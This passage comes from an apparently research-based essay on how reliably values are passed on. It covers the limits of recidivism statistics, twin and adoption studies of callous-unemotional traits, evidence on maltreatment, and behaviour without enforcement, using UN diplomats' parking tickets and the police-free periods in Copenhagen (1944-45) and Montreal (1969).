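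Norway's 20% rate in the earlier edition came from a Nordic study that defined recidivism narrowly. According to *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen for Risk of Sex Crime*, that study counted people as recidivists only if they received a new sentence that the correctional service had to carry out, so an offense that ended in a fine would not have counted.

Even large reviews can confuse arrests with convictions. The 2023 review lists the Bureau's five-year arrest rate for American prisoners, 70.8%, as a "reconviction" rate. The conviction rate was 54.4%. Comparing the 70.8% with European conviction rates would make American prisoners look much worse than they are.

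Even if recidivism were defined the same way everywhere, places would still differ in who they send to prison. Yukhnenko and colleagues pooled seven studies that broke down recidivism by original offense. Compared with people sentenced for violence, those sentenced for property crimes were about 1.5 times as likely to reoffend, those sentenced for traffic offenses about two-thirds as likely, and those sentenced for sexual offenses about half as likely.

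Suppose that in each of two countries 30% of violent offenders reoffend and, in these proportions, so do about 44% of thieves and 20% of traffic offenders. If half of one country's prisoners are violent offenders and half are thieves, its overall rate will be about 37%. If the other country has traffic offenders instead of thieves, its rate will be about 25%. The second country will look far more successful, although its prisons have done no better with any type of offender.

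Something similar may explain part of Norway's low rate. The 2023 figures for Norway, Denmark and Sweden come from a single Nordic compilation, so differences in definition are less likely to explain the gap between them. The three countries and Finland have similar homicide rates, but in 2018 Norway recorded about 1,750 property crimes per 100,000 people, compared with 3,750 to 5,300 in the other three. Norwegians may steal less, victims may report fewer thefts, or police may solve fewer of them. Any of these would lower reconviction even if Norway's prisons were no better. Norwegian prisons may still help, but we can't tell from the national rate alone.

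Conditions outside prison also matter. Yukhnenko and colleagues found more reconviction in countries with higher rates of homicide, robbery and imprisonment, though they compared only twelve countries, too few to show which of these matters most. The COVID-19 pandemic provided clearer evidence. Recidivism fell in all nine countries with reports on the subject, probably because courts worked more slowly and lockdowns left fewer opportunities for crime. It rose again when restrictions ended, so the fall presumably didn't reflect a change in former prisoners' values.

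### Recidivism as evidence about values

The National Academies' committee concluded that recidivism is "an imprecise and incomplete proxy" for a return to crime. The records used to measure it include arrests of innocent people and miss most offenses. In 2020, police heard about only 40% of violent victimizations and 33% of property victimizations in the United States. Police and courts also treat people differently depending on who they are and where they live.

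The committee's other main objection is that recidivism is usually a yes-or-no measure, while people tend to give up crime gradually and with setbacks. A former armed robber who is arrested for shoplifting after four years without an arrest counts as a failure, just like one who commits another armed robbery in his first week. The committee therefore recommended that researchers state exactly which official actions they count, report how often, how seriously and how soon people reoffend, and measure success in work, housing, health and family life.

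In *Recidivism*, Das and Butts (2026) argue that the usual measures track how the justice system operates rather than how individuals change. They warn that judging programs mainly by recidivism penalizes the ones that take on high-risk people or work in heavily policed neighborhoods.

That criticism is partly right, but recidivism still contains some information about individuals. The National Academies accept that official records capture the most serious crimes reasonably well. Recidivism also falls sharply with age. In the 2012 cohort, 81% of people released at 24 or younger were arrested again within five years, compared with 26% of those released at 65 or older, and convictions and returns to prison fell with age in the same way. Police habits alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, although police probably do pay more attention to young men.

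Even with perfect records, recidivism rates couldn't show how often upbringing fails, because they cover only people who have already failed. Of the prisoners released in 2012, 43% had at least ten earlier arrests. Das and Butts cite a study of a less selected group, people placed on federal probation in 2005, in which just over a third were arrested again within eight years. The figure for state prisoners is more than twice as high, but that doesn't show that prison made them worse, since courts generally reserve prison for people with more serious offenses or longer records.

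A country's recidivism rate can rise simply because it imprisons fewer low-risk offenders. If a country releases 900 low-risk prisoners a year, of whom 20% reoffend, and 100 high-risk prisoners, of whom 70% do, its overall rate is 25%. If it then starts fining the low-risk group instead of imprisoning them, the rate for released prisoners rises to 70%, even if everyone behaves exactly as before.

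A new arrest also doesn't show that someone lacks concern for others. More than 75 million American adults have an arrest or criminal record of some kind, and only about 40% of prisoners meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder. Martin, the invented brawler, would probably be rearrested several times despite his remorse. Criminal records make it hard for people leaving prison to find work and housing, and some return to neighborhoods with few jobs or little drug treatment. These conditions can push people back into crime whatever their values.

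Recidivism measures how often punishment and life after release fail to change people who were already selected for breaking the law, and it counts only the failures that police and courts detect. Researchers can use it to help judge a prison program if they compare similar people who did and didn't take part. To measure how often upbringing fails, they would have to start with children, as the Swedish and Dunedin cohort studies did.

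## Twins and adopted children: how much of the failure occurs despite a normal upbringing

Studies of twins and adopted children can partly separate the effects of a child's home from those of the genes that most parents also pass on, which neither the Swedish registers nor the Dunedin study could do. They also provide some evidence on the harder question of how many severe failures happen in homes where the parents did nothing unusual.

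### Dividing up the differences between people

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together. The shared environment is everything apart from genes that makes children in the same home alike, such as the family's income or rules. The unshared environment covers the non-genetic influences that make them different, such as separate friends, illnesses and luck, and estimates of it also include measurement error.

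If these influences simply add up, two equations describe how alike twins should be:

identical-twin correlation = heritability + shared environment

fraternal-twin correlation = ½ × heritability + shared environment

Subtracting one from the other leaves half the heritability, so:

heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

The shared environment is the identical-twin correlation minus the heritability, and the unshared environment is 1 minus the identical-twin correlation.

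The Twins Early Development Study (TEDS) follows twins born in England and Wales from 1994 to 1996. Mothers rated their children's callous-unemotional traits at age seven. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) reports correlations of .65 for identical twins and .35 for fraternal twins. Heritability is therefore 2 × (.65 − .35) = .60, and the shared and unshared environments account for .05 and .35 of the variance. A full statistical model of the same data gives .655, .015 and .330.

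The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If people treat identical twins more alike because they look alike, the formula counts any resulting similarity in the trait as genetic. Because the formula doubles the difference between the two twin correlations, if similar treatment added .05 to the identical-twin correlation, it would add .10 to the heritability estimate.

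### Callous children at seven

The best-known twin result on this subject comes from *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), by the psychologist Essi Viding and her colleagues. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of TEDS twins at the end of their first school year. The researchers counted children as extreme if they scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above average, about the top tenth of a bell curve. Surveys class a much smaller share of adults, about 1%, as psychopaths.

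The team measured how close to the average the twins of extreme children scored. On a scale where the average child scores 0 and the extreme group averages 1, the published estimates for callous-unemotional traits imply that identical co-twins averaged about 0.73 and fraternal co-twins about 0.395. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.67. The team then split the most antisocial children into those with and without extreme callous-unemotional traits.

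| Extreme group at age 7 | Heritability | 95% interval | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callous-unemotional traits | .67 | .47 to .87 | .06 |
| Antisocial behavior with those traits | .81 | .50 to 1.12 | .05 |
| Antisocial behavior without them | .30 | −.10 to .70 | .34 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks for Lykken's distinction between children whose temperament defeats ordinary parents and children whose parents failed them. The two antisocial groups had only 234 and 210 children. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) tabulates the confidence intervals, which are wide enough to include impossible values. A rough calculation from them puts the difference between .81 and .30 right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers compared similar groups at age nine, heritability was .75 for antisocial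 children with callous traits and .53 for those without, and the shared environment had no influence in either group. The strong genetic influence on callous, antisocial children therefore appeared again, but the influence of the home on the others did not.

Tuvblad and colleagues got a very different result in their own study of 1,189 Swedish five-year-olds. Genes accounted for 25% of the differences in callous-unemotional traits and the shared environment for 48%. If one preschool teacher rated both twins, the teacher may have seen them as more alike than they were, which would inflate the estimate for the shared environment. But the same bias should have affected the ratings of impulsiveness, and there the shared environment accounted for only 9%, which was not statistically significant. Families may matter more at five than at seven, or the two questionnaires may measure somewhat different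 things.

DNA evidence also casts doubt on the twin estimates. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) tested whether unrelated children who shared slightly more of their common genetic variants were also more alike in callousness. This method doesn't depend on assumptions about how people treat twins. It gave a heritability of 7%, compared with 64% from twins in the same sample. With 2,930 children the margin of error was large, but even the top of the range was only about 30%. For height, the DNA method gave 42% and the twin method 80%.

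The DNA method misses rare variants and effects that depend on combinations of genes, so its estimates should be lower than those from twin studies. Viding and colleagues still considered the twin estimate valid, but could not explain why the gap was so much wider for callousness than for height. Genes probably do matter a great deal, but the twin estimates are less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest.

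### From seven to sixteen

Takahashi and colleagues used mothers' ratings of 8,958 TEDS twin pairs at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16 to separate each child's underlying level of callous-unemotional traits from its rise or fall over time. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in level. This is higher than the figure for age seven alone, partly because combining several ratings reduces measurement error. Genes accounted for only 43.6% of the differences in how children changed, and the unshared environment accounted for 43.2%. Nearly all of the genetic influence on change was separate from the genetic influence on starting level.

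The shared environment did not contribute significantly to either. It did account for between 20% and 31% of the differences at each of ages 9, 12 and 16, so the twins' common surroundings seem to have affected how callous they were at a given age, but not the overall course of their callousness over the nine years.

Many children's ratings changed a lot between ages 7 and 16, with a correlation of only .31. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 22% of the children in the most callous tenth at 7 would still be there at 16, compared with 10% by chance. Errors in the ratings make children look more changeable than they are, but a callous seven-year-old may still not become a callous adult. In *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, Viding and McCrory (2017) give this as a reason to speak of a child's "developmental risk" rather than call any child a psychopath.

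### Why "highly heritable" does not mean "cannot be taught"

A heritability of .67 means that genetic differences account for about two-thirds of the variation in callousness among the children in a particular population. It doesn't mean that genes fix two-thirds of any one child's callousness and that parents can affect only the rest, as people often assume. Heritability can be high even when teaching is essential.

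Suppose all the parents in a town teach their children not to hit, and do it equally well. Some children learn at once, while others, who are more impulsive by temperament, take years. The differences between these children will be mostly genetic, even though none of them would have learned without the teaching. If half the parents then stopped teaching this, heritability would fall, because the homes would now differ too. High heritability can therefore mean that most families already provide what most children need.

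High heritability also doesn't prevent a trait's average from changing. Height is about 80% heritable in the TEDS twins, yet the average height of European men rose by roughly 11 centimeters between the 1870s and 1980, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Similarly, better parenting throughout a country could make all its children less callous without changing their ranking or the heritability of callousness.

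The figures also apply only to the range of homes in the sample. *Association between childhood maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits in youth* (Todorov, Devine and De Brito, 2023) cites research linking severe deprivation in institutions to callous-unemotional traits in adolescence. A twin study of children living with their families can't measure such an effect.

Many of the standard treatments for conduct problems, which work through parents, do reduce these problems in callous children, according to a meta-analysis described in *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits* reports that some people had misread the early heritability findings to mean that such treatments would help these children less. Callous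 children did start with worse conduct problems than others and often finished with worse ones. It was less clear that they became less callous. In trials that also taught parents to be warmer and more responsive, young children's conduct problems more often fell into the normal range and their empathy increased.

### How a child's temperament provokes harsh parenting

Genes can also affect behavior by changing how other people treat a child. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, illustrate this with a trip to the grocery store. A child demands candy, the parent refuses, the child throws a tantrum, and the embarrassed parent gives in. The child gets candy and the parent gets some quiet, so both are more likely to do the same next time. The parent may shout at the child later, but that is too late to undo the lesson. A fearless child, who minds punishment less, will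 push further on the next trip.

Over months this becomes a cycle of harsh and inconsistent discipline, with fewer of the pleasant moments that make a child want to please a parent. An irritable baby can start the cycle in a family that would have coped well with an easier baby. Hyde and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of twin and adoption studies in which children's own genes accounted for over 40% of the variation in how harshly their parents treated them.

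Related parents and children also share genes that may make both short-tempered, so a link between a parent's hostility and a child's anger could be genetic. Studying adoptive families removes that explanation. In one analysis of adoptive families, certain traits in the birth parents predicted the child's anger at four and a half, the anger predicted the adoptive parents' hostility at six, and the hostility predicted more behavior problems at seven. The birth parents did not raise the child, so the child's inherited temperament most likely provoked the adoptive parents' hostility, which then made the behavior worse.

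A twin study would count much of this chain as heritability because it starts with the child's genes, yet a parent who learned not to give in to tantrums, or not to respond with anger, could interrupt it. Ordinary studies also overstate the damage harsh parents do, since some of the harshness is a response to the child. In another twin study that Hyde and colleagues describe, the link between harsh parenting and callous-unemotional traits was almost entirely genetic, while the link with parental warmth was about half genetic and half environmental.

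### Adopted children, and identical twins treated differently

The most direct evidence that parents can offset an inherited risk comes from the Early Growth and Development Study, which follows 561 American adopted children, most of whom joined their families within days of birth. Researchers asked the birth mothers about their histories of serious antisocial behavior. They also filmed some adoptive mothers for three minutes as they got their 18-month-olds to tidy up toys, and counted praise such as "good job".

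Adopted children whose birth mothers had been more antisocial showed more callous behavior at 27 months, though the association was weak (a standardized effect of .16, where 1 would be a perfect match). The effect was .24 when the adoptive mother gave little praise and .01 when she gave a lot, so the inherited risk nearly disappeared with frequent praise. More praise also predicted less callous behavior overall, even after the researchers adjusted for the child's behavior at 18 months.

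The study shows that a genetic risk can depend on what parents do, but not that praise prevents psychopathy. The children were toddlers, few had serious problems, and the adoptive families were richer and more stable than most. The birth mothers had also carried the children, so part of the "inherited" risk could come from pregnancy. In twin research on older children, Hyde and colleagues similarly report that callous-unemotional traits were less heritable where parents were warm, involved and seldom harsh.

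For adults, *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a review of genetically informative studies, describes research on 18,070 Swedish adoptees and their relatives. A higher risk of crime in the biological family multiplied an adoptee's odds of being convicted of any crime by 1.5, and a higher risk in the adoptive family multiplied them by 1.3 to 1.4. The adoptive home thus mattered nearly as much as the biological family. Unlike in the American study, the researchers found no sign that a good home weakened the effect of inherited risk.

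Identical twins provide another test, because they have the same genes and parents. If the twin treated more harshly also behaves worse, genes can't explain the difference. *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression* (Waller, Hyde and colleagues, 2018) examined 227 identical pairs aged 6 to 11. The twin who received harsher treatment was more aggressive and more callous, and the twin who received more warmth was less callous. The results were similar across sexes, ages and family incomes, except that harshness was more strongly linked to aggression in poorer families.

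However, parents supplied the information on both parenting and behavior. According to the University of Michigan's *Antisocial behaviors in children linked to parenting*, parents rated statements such as "I often lose my temper with my child", and mothers rated the children's behavior. A mother who finds one twin difficult may give that child worse ratings on both measures. The study also measured parenting and behavior at the same time, so parents may have been reacting to existing differences between the twins. *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology* raises the same possibility about parents' differing treatment of twins in general.

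Studies that follow twins over time can better show whether harsh parenting comes before callousness or after it, and they have found weaker effects of parenting. Takahashi and colleagues describe an earlier study of identical TEDS twins in which harsh parenting did not predict later callous-unemotional traits once the researchers allowed for the twins' earlier differences. *Reciprocal Effects Between Negative Parenting and Children's Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Pezzoli and colleagues, 2024) found that negative parenting had only a small influence on these traits between ages 7 and 12 in 9,260 TEDS pairs. Children's callousness also had little effect on later parenting, so the cycle of provocation and harshness may have most of its effect before school age.

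The editorial on callous-unemotional traits and parenting, a response to this study, argues that Pezzoli and colleagues measured smacking, shouting and angry feelings, when a lack of warmth may matter more for callousness. This is plausible and fits the adoption results, but it isn't settled. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* returned to the 227-pair sample in adolescence and found that the link with harshness held up, while the link with warmth was less robust. This may be because warmth matters most in the first years.

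The distinction between primary and secondary psychopathy may apply to callous children too. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in twins in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, using anxiety to identify the secondary kind. In both an American sample of 1,196 children and a TEDS sample of 13,486, the unshared environment had more influence on callous-unemotional traits in more anxious children. Genetic influence was weaker in anxious children in the larger sample, but that result depended on how they set up the model. They had no measure of trauma, so these data can't show whether adversity produces the secondary kind. If it does, an average heritability for all callous children covers large differences in how much upbringing mattered.

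### Maltreatment and 3% of the variance

*A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* (de Ruiter, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) opens with the account of a 35-year-old violent offender who scored 38 out of 40 on the PCL-R. He told interviewers that his father and older brothers used to hit him with a broom and make him sit in a corner with hot peppers in his mouth.

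De Ruiter and colleagues pooled 47 studies of 12,737 people and found a correlation of .20 between maltreatment and psychopathy. Neglect (.21) and physical abuse (.19) correlated more strongly with psychopathy than sexual abuse did (.10). Maltreatment correlated at .22 with the antisocial side of psychopathy but only .11 with its emotional side, which includes callousness. Maltreatment may therefore do more to make people impulsive and aggressive than to make them indifferent.

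*Child maltreatment increases the risk for callous-unemotional traits* (Zhong and Chan, 2025) combined 37 studies of 26,010 people and found an average correlation of .18 between maltreatment and these traits. Squaring the correlation gives .032, so maltreatment accounts for about 3% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits.

Even a cause that affects its victims badly can't account for much of the variation in a whole population if it is rare. Suppose that 10% of children are maltreated. A correlation of .18 then means that they score 0.6 standard deviations higher on average than other children. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, and 1% of the other children are above some extreme cutoff, about 4.3% of the maltreated children will be above it.

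| Per 10,000 children | Children | Above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Maltreated | 1,000 | 43 |
| Not maltreated | 9,000 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 133 |

So an influence that accounts for 3% of the variance can be associated with more than four times the risk of an extreme outcome. Two-thirds of the extreme cases would still be children whom nobody had maltreated, because there are so many more of these children. If maltreatment caused the whole difference in risk, ending it would prevent about a quarter of the extreme cases.

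The 3% also leaves out most of what parents do. It excludes the benefits of ordinary parenting, as well as any coldness, inconsistency or absence that doesn't meet a definition of maltreatment. Measurement error lowers the figure too. Most of the studies relied on adults' memories of childhood, and when de Ruiter and colleagues corrected for unreliable measures, their correlation rose from .20 to .24. Zhong and Chan found a correlation of .24 in community samples but only .07 in clinical ones, perhaps because people in treatment differ less from one another in both their histories and their traits.

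Other problems make the correlation overstate the effect of maltreatment. Parents who maltreat their children may also pass on genes for aggression, difficult children may provoke some of the harshness, and callous adults may exaggerate their childhood suffering to excuse themselves. Studies that begin with documented abuse avoid this exaggeration. De Ruiter and colleagues describe one that followed 652 children with court-confirmed abuse or neglect, who had higher PCL-R scores as young adults than 489 people from similar backgrounds, but there were too few such studies to analyze separately. Todorov and colleagues pooled 29 studies of children and adolescents and found a moderate association. They concluded that only studies that follow children over time and account for genes could show whether maltreatment is a cause.

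### How many severe failures follow an ordinary upbringing

The heritability of .67 for callousness in the twin studies reflects only differences within the sample, so it would be the same if every family were excellent or if every family were equally bad. It therefore can't show that two-thirds of callous children had good parents.

Cohort studies give a rough upper limit on the share of failures that occur despite a normal upbringing. In Dunedin, about three-quarters of the boys whose antisocial behavior persisted from childhood (42 of 55) had not been maltreated by the study's definition. In Sweden, about four-fifths of persistent violent offenders had no parent with a recorded conviction for violence, though a more complete register might lower that to about half. Many of these people's homes were inadequate in other ways, so the true share must be lower.

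The share of severe failures that follow a normal upbringing is very unlikely to be close to zero. Callous-unemotional traits vary widely among children from ordinary families, and in most of the twin studies, differences between those families explain little of the variation. The most defensible conclusion is that a substantial minority of severe failures, and possibly a majority, follow an upbringing that would have been good enough for most children. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

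The adoption results also make it harder to say that a child failed "despite" a normal upbringing. If a toddler with a high inherited risk does badly with a mother who gives an average amount of praise, but would have done well with one who gave a lot, then the ordinary upbringing didn't suit that child. Lykken thought the same of his fearless boys. A count of failures in ordinary homes would include these children along with any whom no known kind of parenting could have helped.

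A direct estimate of the share of severe failures that come from ordinary homes would need data on upbringing and adult outcomes for the same people. The twin studies mostly rate callousness in children and don't follow them long enough to see which become dangerous adults. The American adoption results come from toddlers, and the Swedish ones compare odds without giving the rate of serious violence in good adoptive homes. Adoption agencies also screen parents, so the adoption studies include few bad homes. Researchers would have to observe parenting repeatedly from infancy, decide what counts as ordinary before they know how the children turn out, and then assess psychopathy and persistent violence in adulthood. If 1% of people have the severe outcome, a cohort of 10,000 would yield about 100 cases, enough to estimate the share from ordinary homes to within about ten percentage points, while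 a cohort the size of Dunedin's would yield only about ten cases.

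## What the rates together say about how reliably values are passed on

The rates in the earlier sections come from different countries and measure different things, but they are easier to compare when applied to an imagined population of 100,000 adults.

| Measure | People per 100,000 | How someone gets counted | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy on Hare's checklists | 600 to 1,200 | A trained rater's score above a chosen cutoff | British household survey; pooled PCL-R studies in Sanz-García and colleagues |
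| Antisocial personality disorder (ASPD), lifetime | 4,300 | Answers to an interviewer about conduct since childhood | United States, NESARC-III |
| Ever convicted of violence | 3,900 | Court records from age 15 | Sweden, Falk and colleagues |
| Convicted of violence three or more times | 1,000 | The same records | Sweden, Falk and colleagues |

Adding up the rows would count some people several times. The 1,000 repeat offenders are all among the 3,900 people with a violent conviction. Martin, the invented brawler, has ASPD and may also have several convictions, because the same fights that count toward the diagnosis can put him in court. They would also add to his PCL-R score. The overlap appears in the Swedish data, where Falk and colleagues found a hospital diagnosis of some personality disorder in 0.4% of their nonviolent comparison group, 3% of people with one or two violent convictions,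 9% of those with three to ten, and 22% of those with 11 or more.

The overlap is only partial, though. The table would describe 4,300 people in total if all of them had ASPD, and up to 9,400 if only the two conviction rows overlapped. The actual total is between these figures. For example, if 40% of people with a violent conviction had ASPD, which is roughly the rate among prisoners, the ASPD and violent conviction groups together would contain about 6,600 people.

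Subtracting each row from 100,000 separately suggests that socialization is "96 to 99% reliable". This is the most generous reading these figures allow, because someone who avoids one outcome may still have another. Between about 91% and 96% of people avoid every outcome in the table.

Even that claim depends on a low standard. The 96 to 99% includes everyone without one kind of gross failure, and some of these people have poor values. A man with no diagnosis and no convictions may still cheat his business partners, abandon his children and feel nothing for anyone outside his family. The figure is also an average over every kind of upbringing, from careful to brutal. Adequate parenting probably fails less often than the average suggests, but a substantial minority of severe failures, and possibly a majority, follow an ordinary upbringing.

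### Why the true rate could be lower or higher

Some of the people in the table care about others and know the rules, but are included because of poverty, addiction or youth. Prison itself can also produce signs of ASPD. Schnittker and colleagues point out that prisoners often have to become suspicious, aggressive and comfortable with deceit, and these adjustments resemble symptoms of the disorder.

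Addiction could account for more. In Sweden, 13% of people with one or two violent convictions had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, compared with 60% of those with 11 or more. If addiction explained all the violence of people with such a diagnosis, excluding them would lower the rate of persistent violent offending from 1.0% to about 0.7%. That is the largest correction these diagnoses could justify, since some callous people also misuse alcohol or drugs.

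For ASPD, the correction could be much larger, because a lifetime diagnosis can rest on things people did when young. About a fifth admitted seriously violating others' rights in a three-year follow-up, and counting only them would reduce the 4,300 to about 900.

Other errors make the counts too low. People hide what they do, especially at home. *Forråelsen. Kvinder, sædelighed og kriminalitet i Danmark under 2. Verdenskrig*, a study of crime in wartime Denmark, found that reports and convictions for incest and child sexual abuse rose because a new penal code took effect in 1933 and public trust in the police grew. At least part of the rise therefore came from exposing abuse that had previously stayed hidden, so earlier conviction counts understated how common such abuse was.

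Much harm is also legal. Anna, the invented finance director, can take credit for her colleagues' work for thirty years without breaking a law. Lying to a lover and humiliating a child are usually legal too, and a survey of ASPD would detect them only if they were part of a wider pattern.

The hardest cases to count are wrongs that a whole society approves of. A slaveholder in Virginia in 1820 could have been an affectionate father, an honest borrower and a regular churchgoer. He would have had no convictions and no diagnosis, and by the standards of the people who raised him, his socialization had succeeded. A high transmission rate is good only if the values are good, and none of the four measures can show whether they are. So there is no obvious limit to how far corrections could raise the count of bad values, though there is a rough limit to how far they could lower it.

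### Good behavior under enforcement

All of these people live among police, courts, employers and neighbors, so some may behave well only because they expect to get caught if they don't.

In *General Prevention*, the Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes (1952) gives an example of obedience without agreement. He describes how hundreds of thousands of families in a blacked-out city under enemy occupation carefully covered their windows every night. They thought the occupier had no right to give them orders, but any light was easy to see, and showing one wasn't worth the risk. After a while they did it out of habit.

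Andenaes distinguishes three ways in which punishment keeps people law-abiding: it frightens them, it teaches them that an act is wrong, and it builds habits they follow without thinking about punishment. So enforcement helps to form people's values as well as hide them, and suspending it briefly removes only the fear.

Andenaes thought that little besides fear kept many ordinary people honest about taxes. In 1945 Norway called in its paper money and made people register their bank accounts and securities. This showed that people in some districts had previously declared only a small percentage of their bank holdings. He concluded that almost everyone who could evade tax without risk had done so. However, he gives no national figures, and during the occupation some Norwegians may have felt no duty to pay taxes to a government under German control.

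Better evidence comes from cases in which researchers can compare the same people, or at least the same city, with and without enforcement.

### Diplomats and parking tickets

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York have immunity from prosecution, so until late 2002 they could ignore parking tickets. The city still issued the tickets, which left a record of who broke the rules when there was no penalty. Fisman and Miguel used that record to compare officials from 149 countries in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007). Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, with fines totaling over $18 million. The most common violation was parking in a no-standing or loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business entrance.

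In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to take away the diplomatic license plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The average diplomat's unpaid tickets fell from 0.90 per month before the change to 0.02 per month afterward. Fisman and Miguel estimate the fall at over 98%. Violations had also dropped after the attacks of September 2001, but the fall in late 2002 was much steeper.

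| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Kenya (the median country) | 7.8 | 0.04 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Someone who observed only the years after 2002 would see almost no difference between Kuwaitis and Norwegians. They could infer almost nothing from either group's good behavior under enforcement about how that group would behave without it.

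The years before 2002 also show that some people need no enforcement. For 22 of the 149 countries, the rate of unpaid tickets rounded to zero. A few of these countries had tiny missions, and diplomats from Turkey and Oman parked illegally but paid the fines. Others had large missions, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, and their diplomats either parked legally or paid their fines.

Fisman and Miguel attribute much of the difference to norms that diplomats brought from home. They compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each country, based mainly on surveys of experts and investors. After adjusting for mission size, they found that a drop in corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's went with about 80% fewer violations. The pattern also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, so the demands of work don't explain it.

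Home norms are only part of the explanation. The simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was .18. Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly good corruption score, while Colombia and Ecuador had poor scores and almost no unpaid tickets. Diplomats may also have feared trouble at home. But Fisman and Miguel found only 25 stories about the tickets in 504 European news outlets, and diplomats who got tickets early in their stay did not leave New York any sooner, though they admit that neither finding settles the question.

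There is also weak evidence that good habits faded with time. Diplomats collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed, and the proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. The paper's text gives the average increase as 8.4% a month, but its table measures time on a logarithmic scale, which implies an increase of only about 6% each time a stay doubles in length. The difference between countries was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers followed changes within individual diplomats.

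Many educated, successful diplomats will ignore a minor rule for their own convenience when they face no penalty, but their colleagues from other countries often won't. We can't learn much about severe failure from either group, because parking habits may be a poor guide to whether someone would hurt other people. By a rough calculation from the size of each mission in 1998, the ten worst countries supplied about 5% of the diplomats and 37% of the unpaid tickets. This resembles the concentration of violent crime in Sweden, except that the tickets are concentrated by nationality. Many of the worst parkers had probably learned the norms of their own governments quite well.

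### Two cities without police

Cities that lose their police provide evidence on more serious crimes. On September 19, 1944, the German occupiers dissolved the Danish police. They arrested 1,967 officers and sent them to camps in Germany, where about 90 died, according to The Copenhagen Post (2014). Denmark had no regular police until the German surrender in May 1945. Jørgen Trolle, who ran the state prosecutor's office in Copenhagen, described the result in a memoir whose title means "Seven Months without Police".

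Robbery rose sharply. Trolle (1945), in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi*, reports 10 robberies in Copenhagen in 1939 and 116 in 1943, when the war had already made the city more dangerous. There were about 100 in November 1944 alone and 219 in February 1945, about 60 of which he considered political. Insurance companies told him that theft claims tripled immediately after the arrests and settled at about twice the 1943 level within a month.

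Some otherwise respectable people took advantage. Residents who lost their ration coupons had previously paid a fine of roughly the coupons' black-market value, to discourage them from selling the coupons and asking for more. Once nobody could impose the fine, reports of lost coupons rose sixfold. Trolle also thought many reports of theft were attempts to cheat insurers.

Yet most daily life remained orderly. Drivers obeyed traffic laws, shops closed on time, and merchants mostly respected the legal maximum prices. Embezzlement, most kinds of fraud, and clearly nonpolitical murder did not seem to increase. Trolle concluded that public order rests largely on a common respect for the law as well as on the physical force of the police.

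His own evidence suggests that fear of consequences explains part of this. The crimes that increased most were those in which offenders could hope to stay unknown. An embezzler's employer usually knows who took the money, and can fire him at once or report him when the police return. Reputation also mattered, since few people wanted others to see them as thugs exploiting the situation. This social enforcement continued without the police, as did the courts and prisons. From late October an unarmed watch corps also patrolled the city, though it could do little unless it caught someone in the act. Judges imposed much heavier sentences, but Trolle found that these could not make up for the low risk of getting caught.

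The comparison with normal times is rough for other reasons. The war had spread weapons and poverty, the Germans bought stolen goods, and both resistance groups and Danes in German service committed robberies. Robberies fell to 96 in April, while the police were still gone. Nobody knows the true number of crimes, because there were no police to investigate them. Trolle checked rumors of widespread rape against hospital admissions and found very few cases, but hospitals would have missed most sexual abuse inside families.

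A shorter episode took place in Montreal on October 7, 1969, when 3,800 police officers walked off the job over pay. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* lists seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed holdups and over 450 break-ins in roughly 16 hours. In the evening, taxi drivers protesting against a limousine company's airport monopoly led a crowd to its garage, where rioters burned vehicles and someone shot and killed a provincial police officer. The crowd then moved downtown, and looting spread.

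Montreal was already a violent city, with frequent bank robberies, separatist bombings and angry protests, so the strike was not the only cause. There was also still some enforcement, because provincial police were on duty and soldiers arrived later. Time magazine reported that same month that a fairly small group of criminals, militant students and separatists did most of the damage. Opportunists joined once the looting had begun, and ordinary citizens mostly just ran red lights.

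Andenaes describes a similar sequence in Copenhagen, where established criminals acted first and weaker people followed when they saw crimes go unpunished. In both cities, a small share of the population was enough to cause a big rise in crime, so most people evidently do not start robbing others as soon as the police disappear. Even if a different group of three people had committed each of Copenhagen's 219 robberies in February, the robbers would have made up less than 0.1% of the city's population of about 700,000. In Montreal, which had more than a million people, even 5,000 robbers, burglars and rioters would have been less than half a percent.

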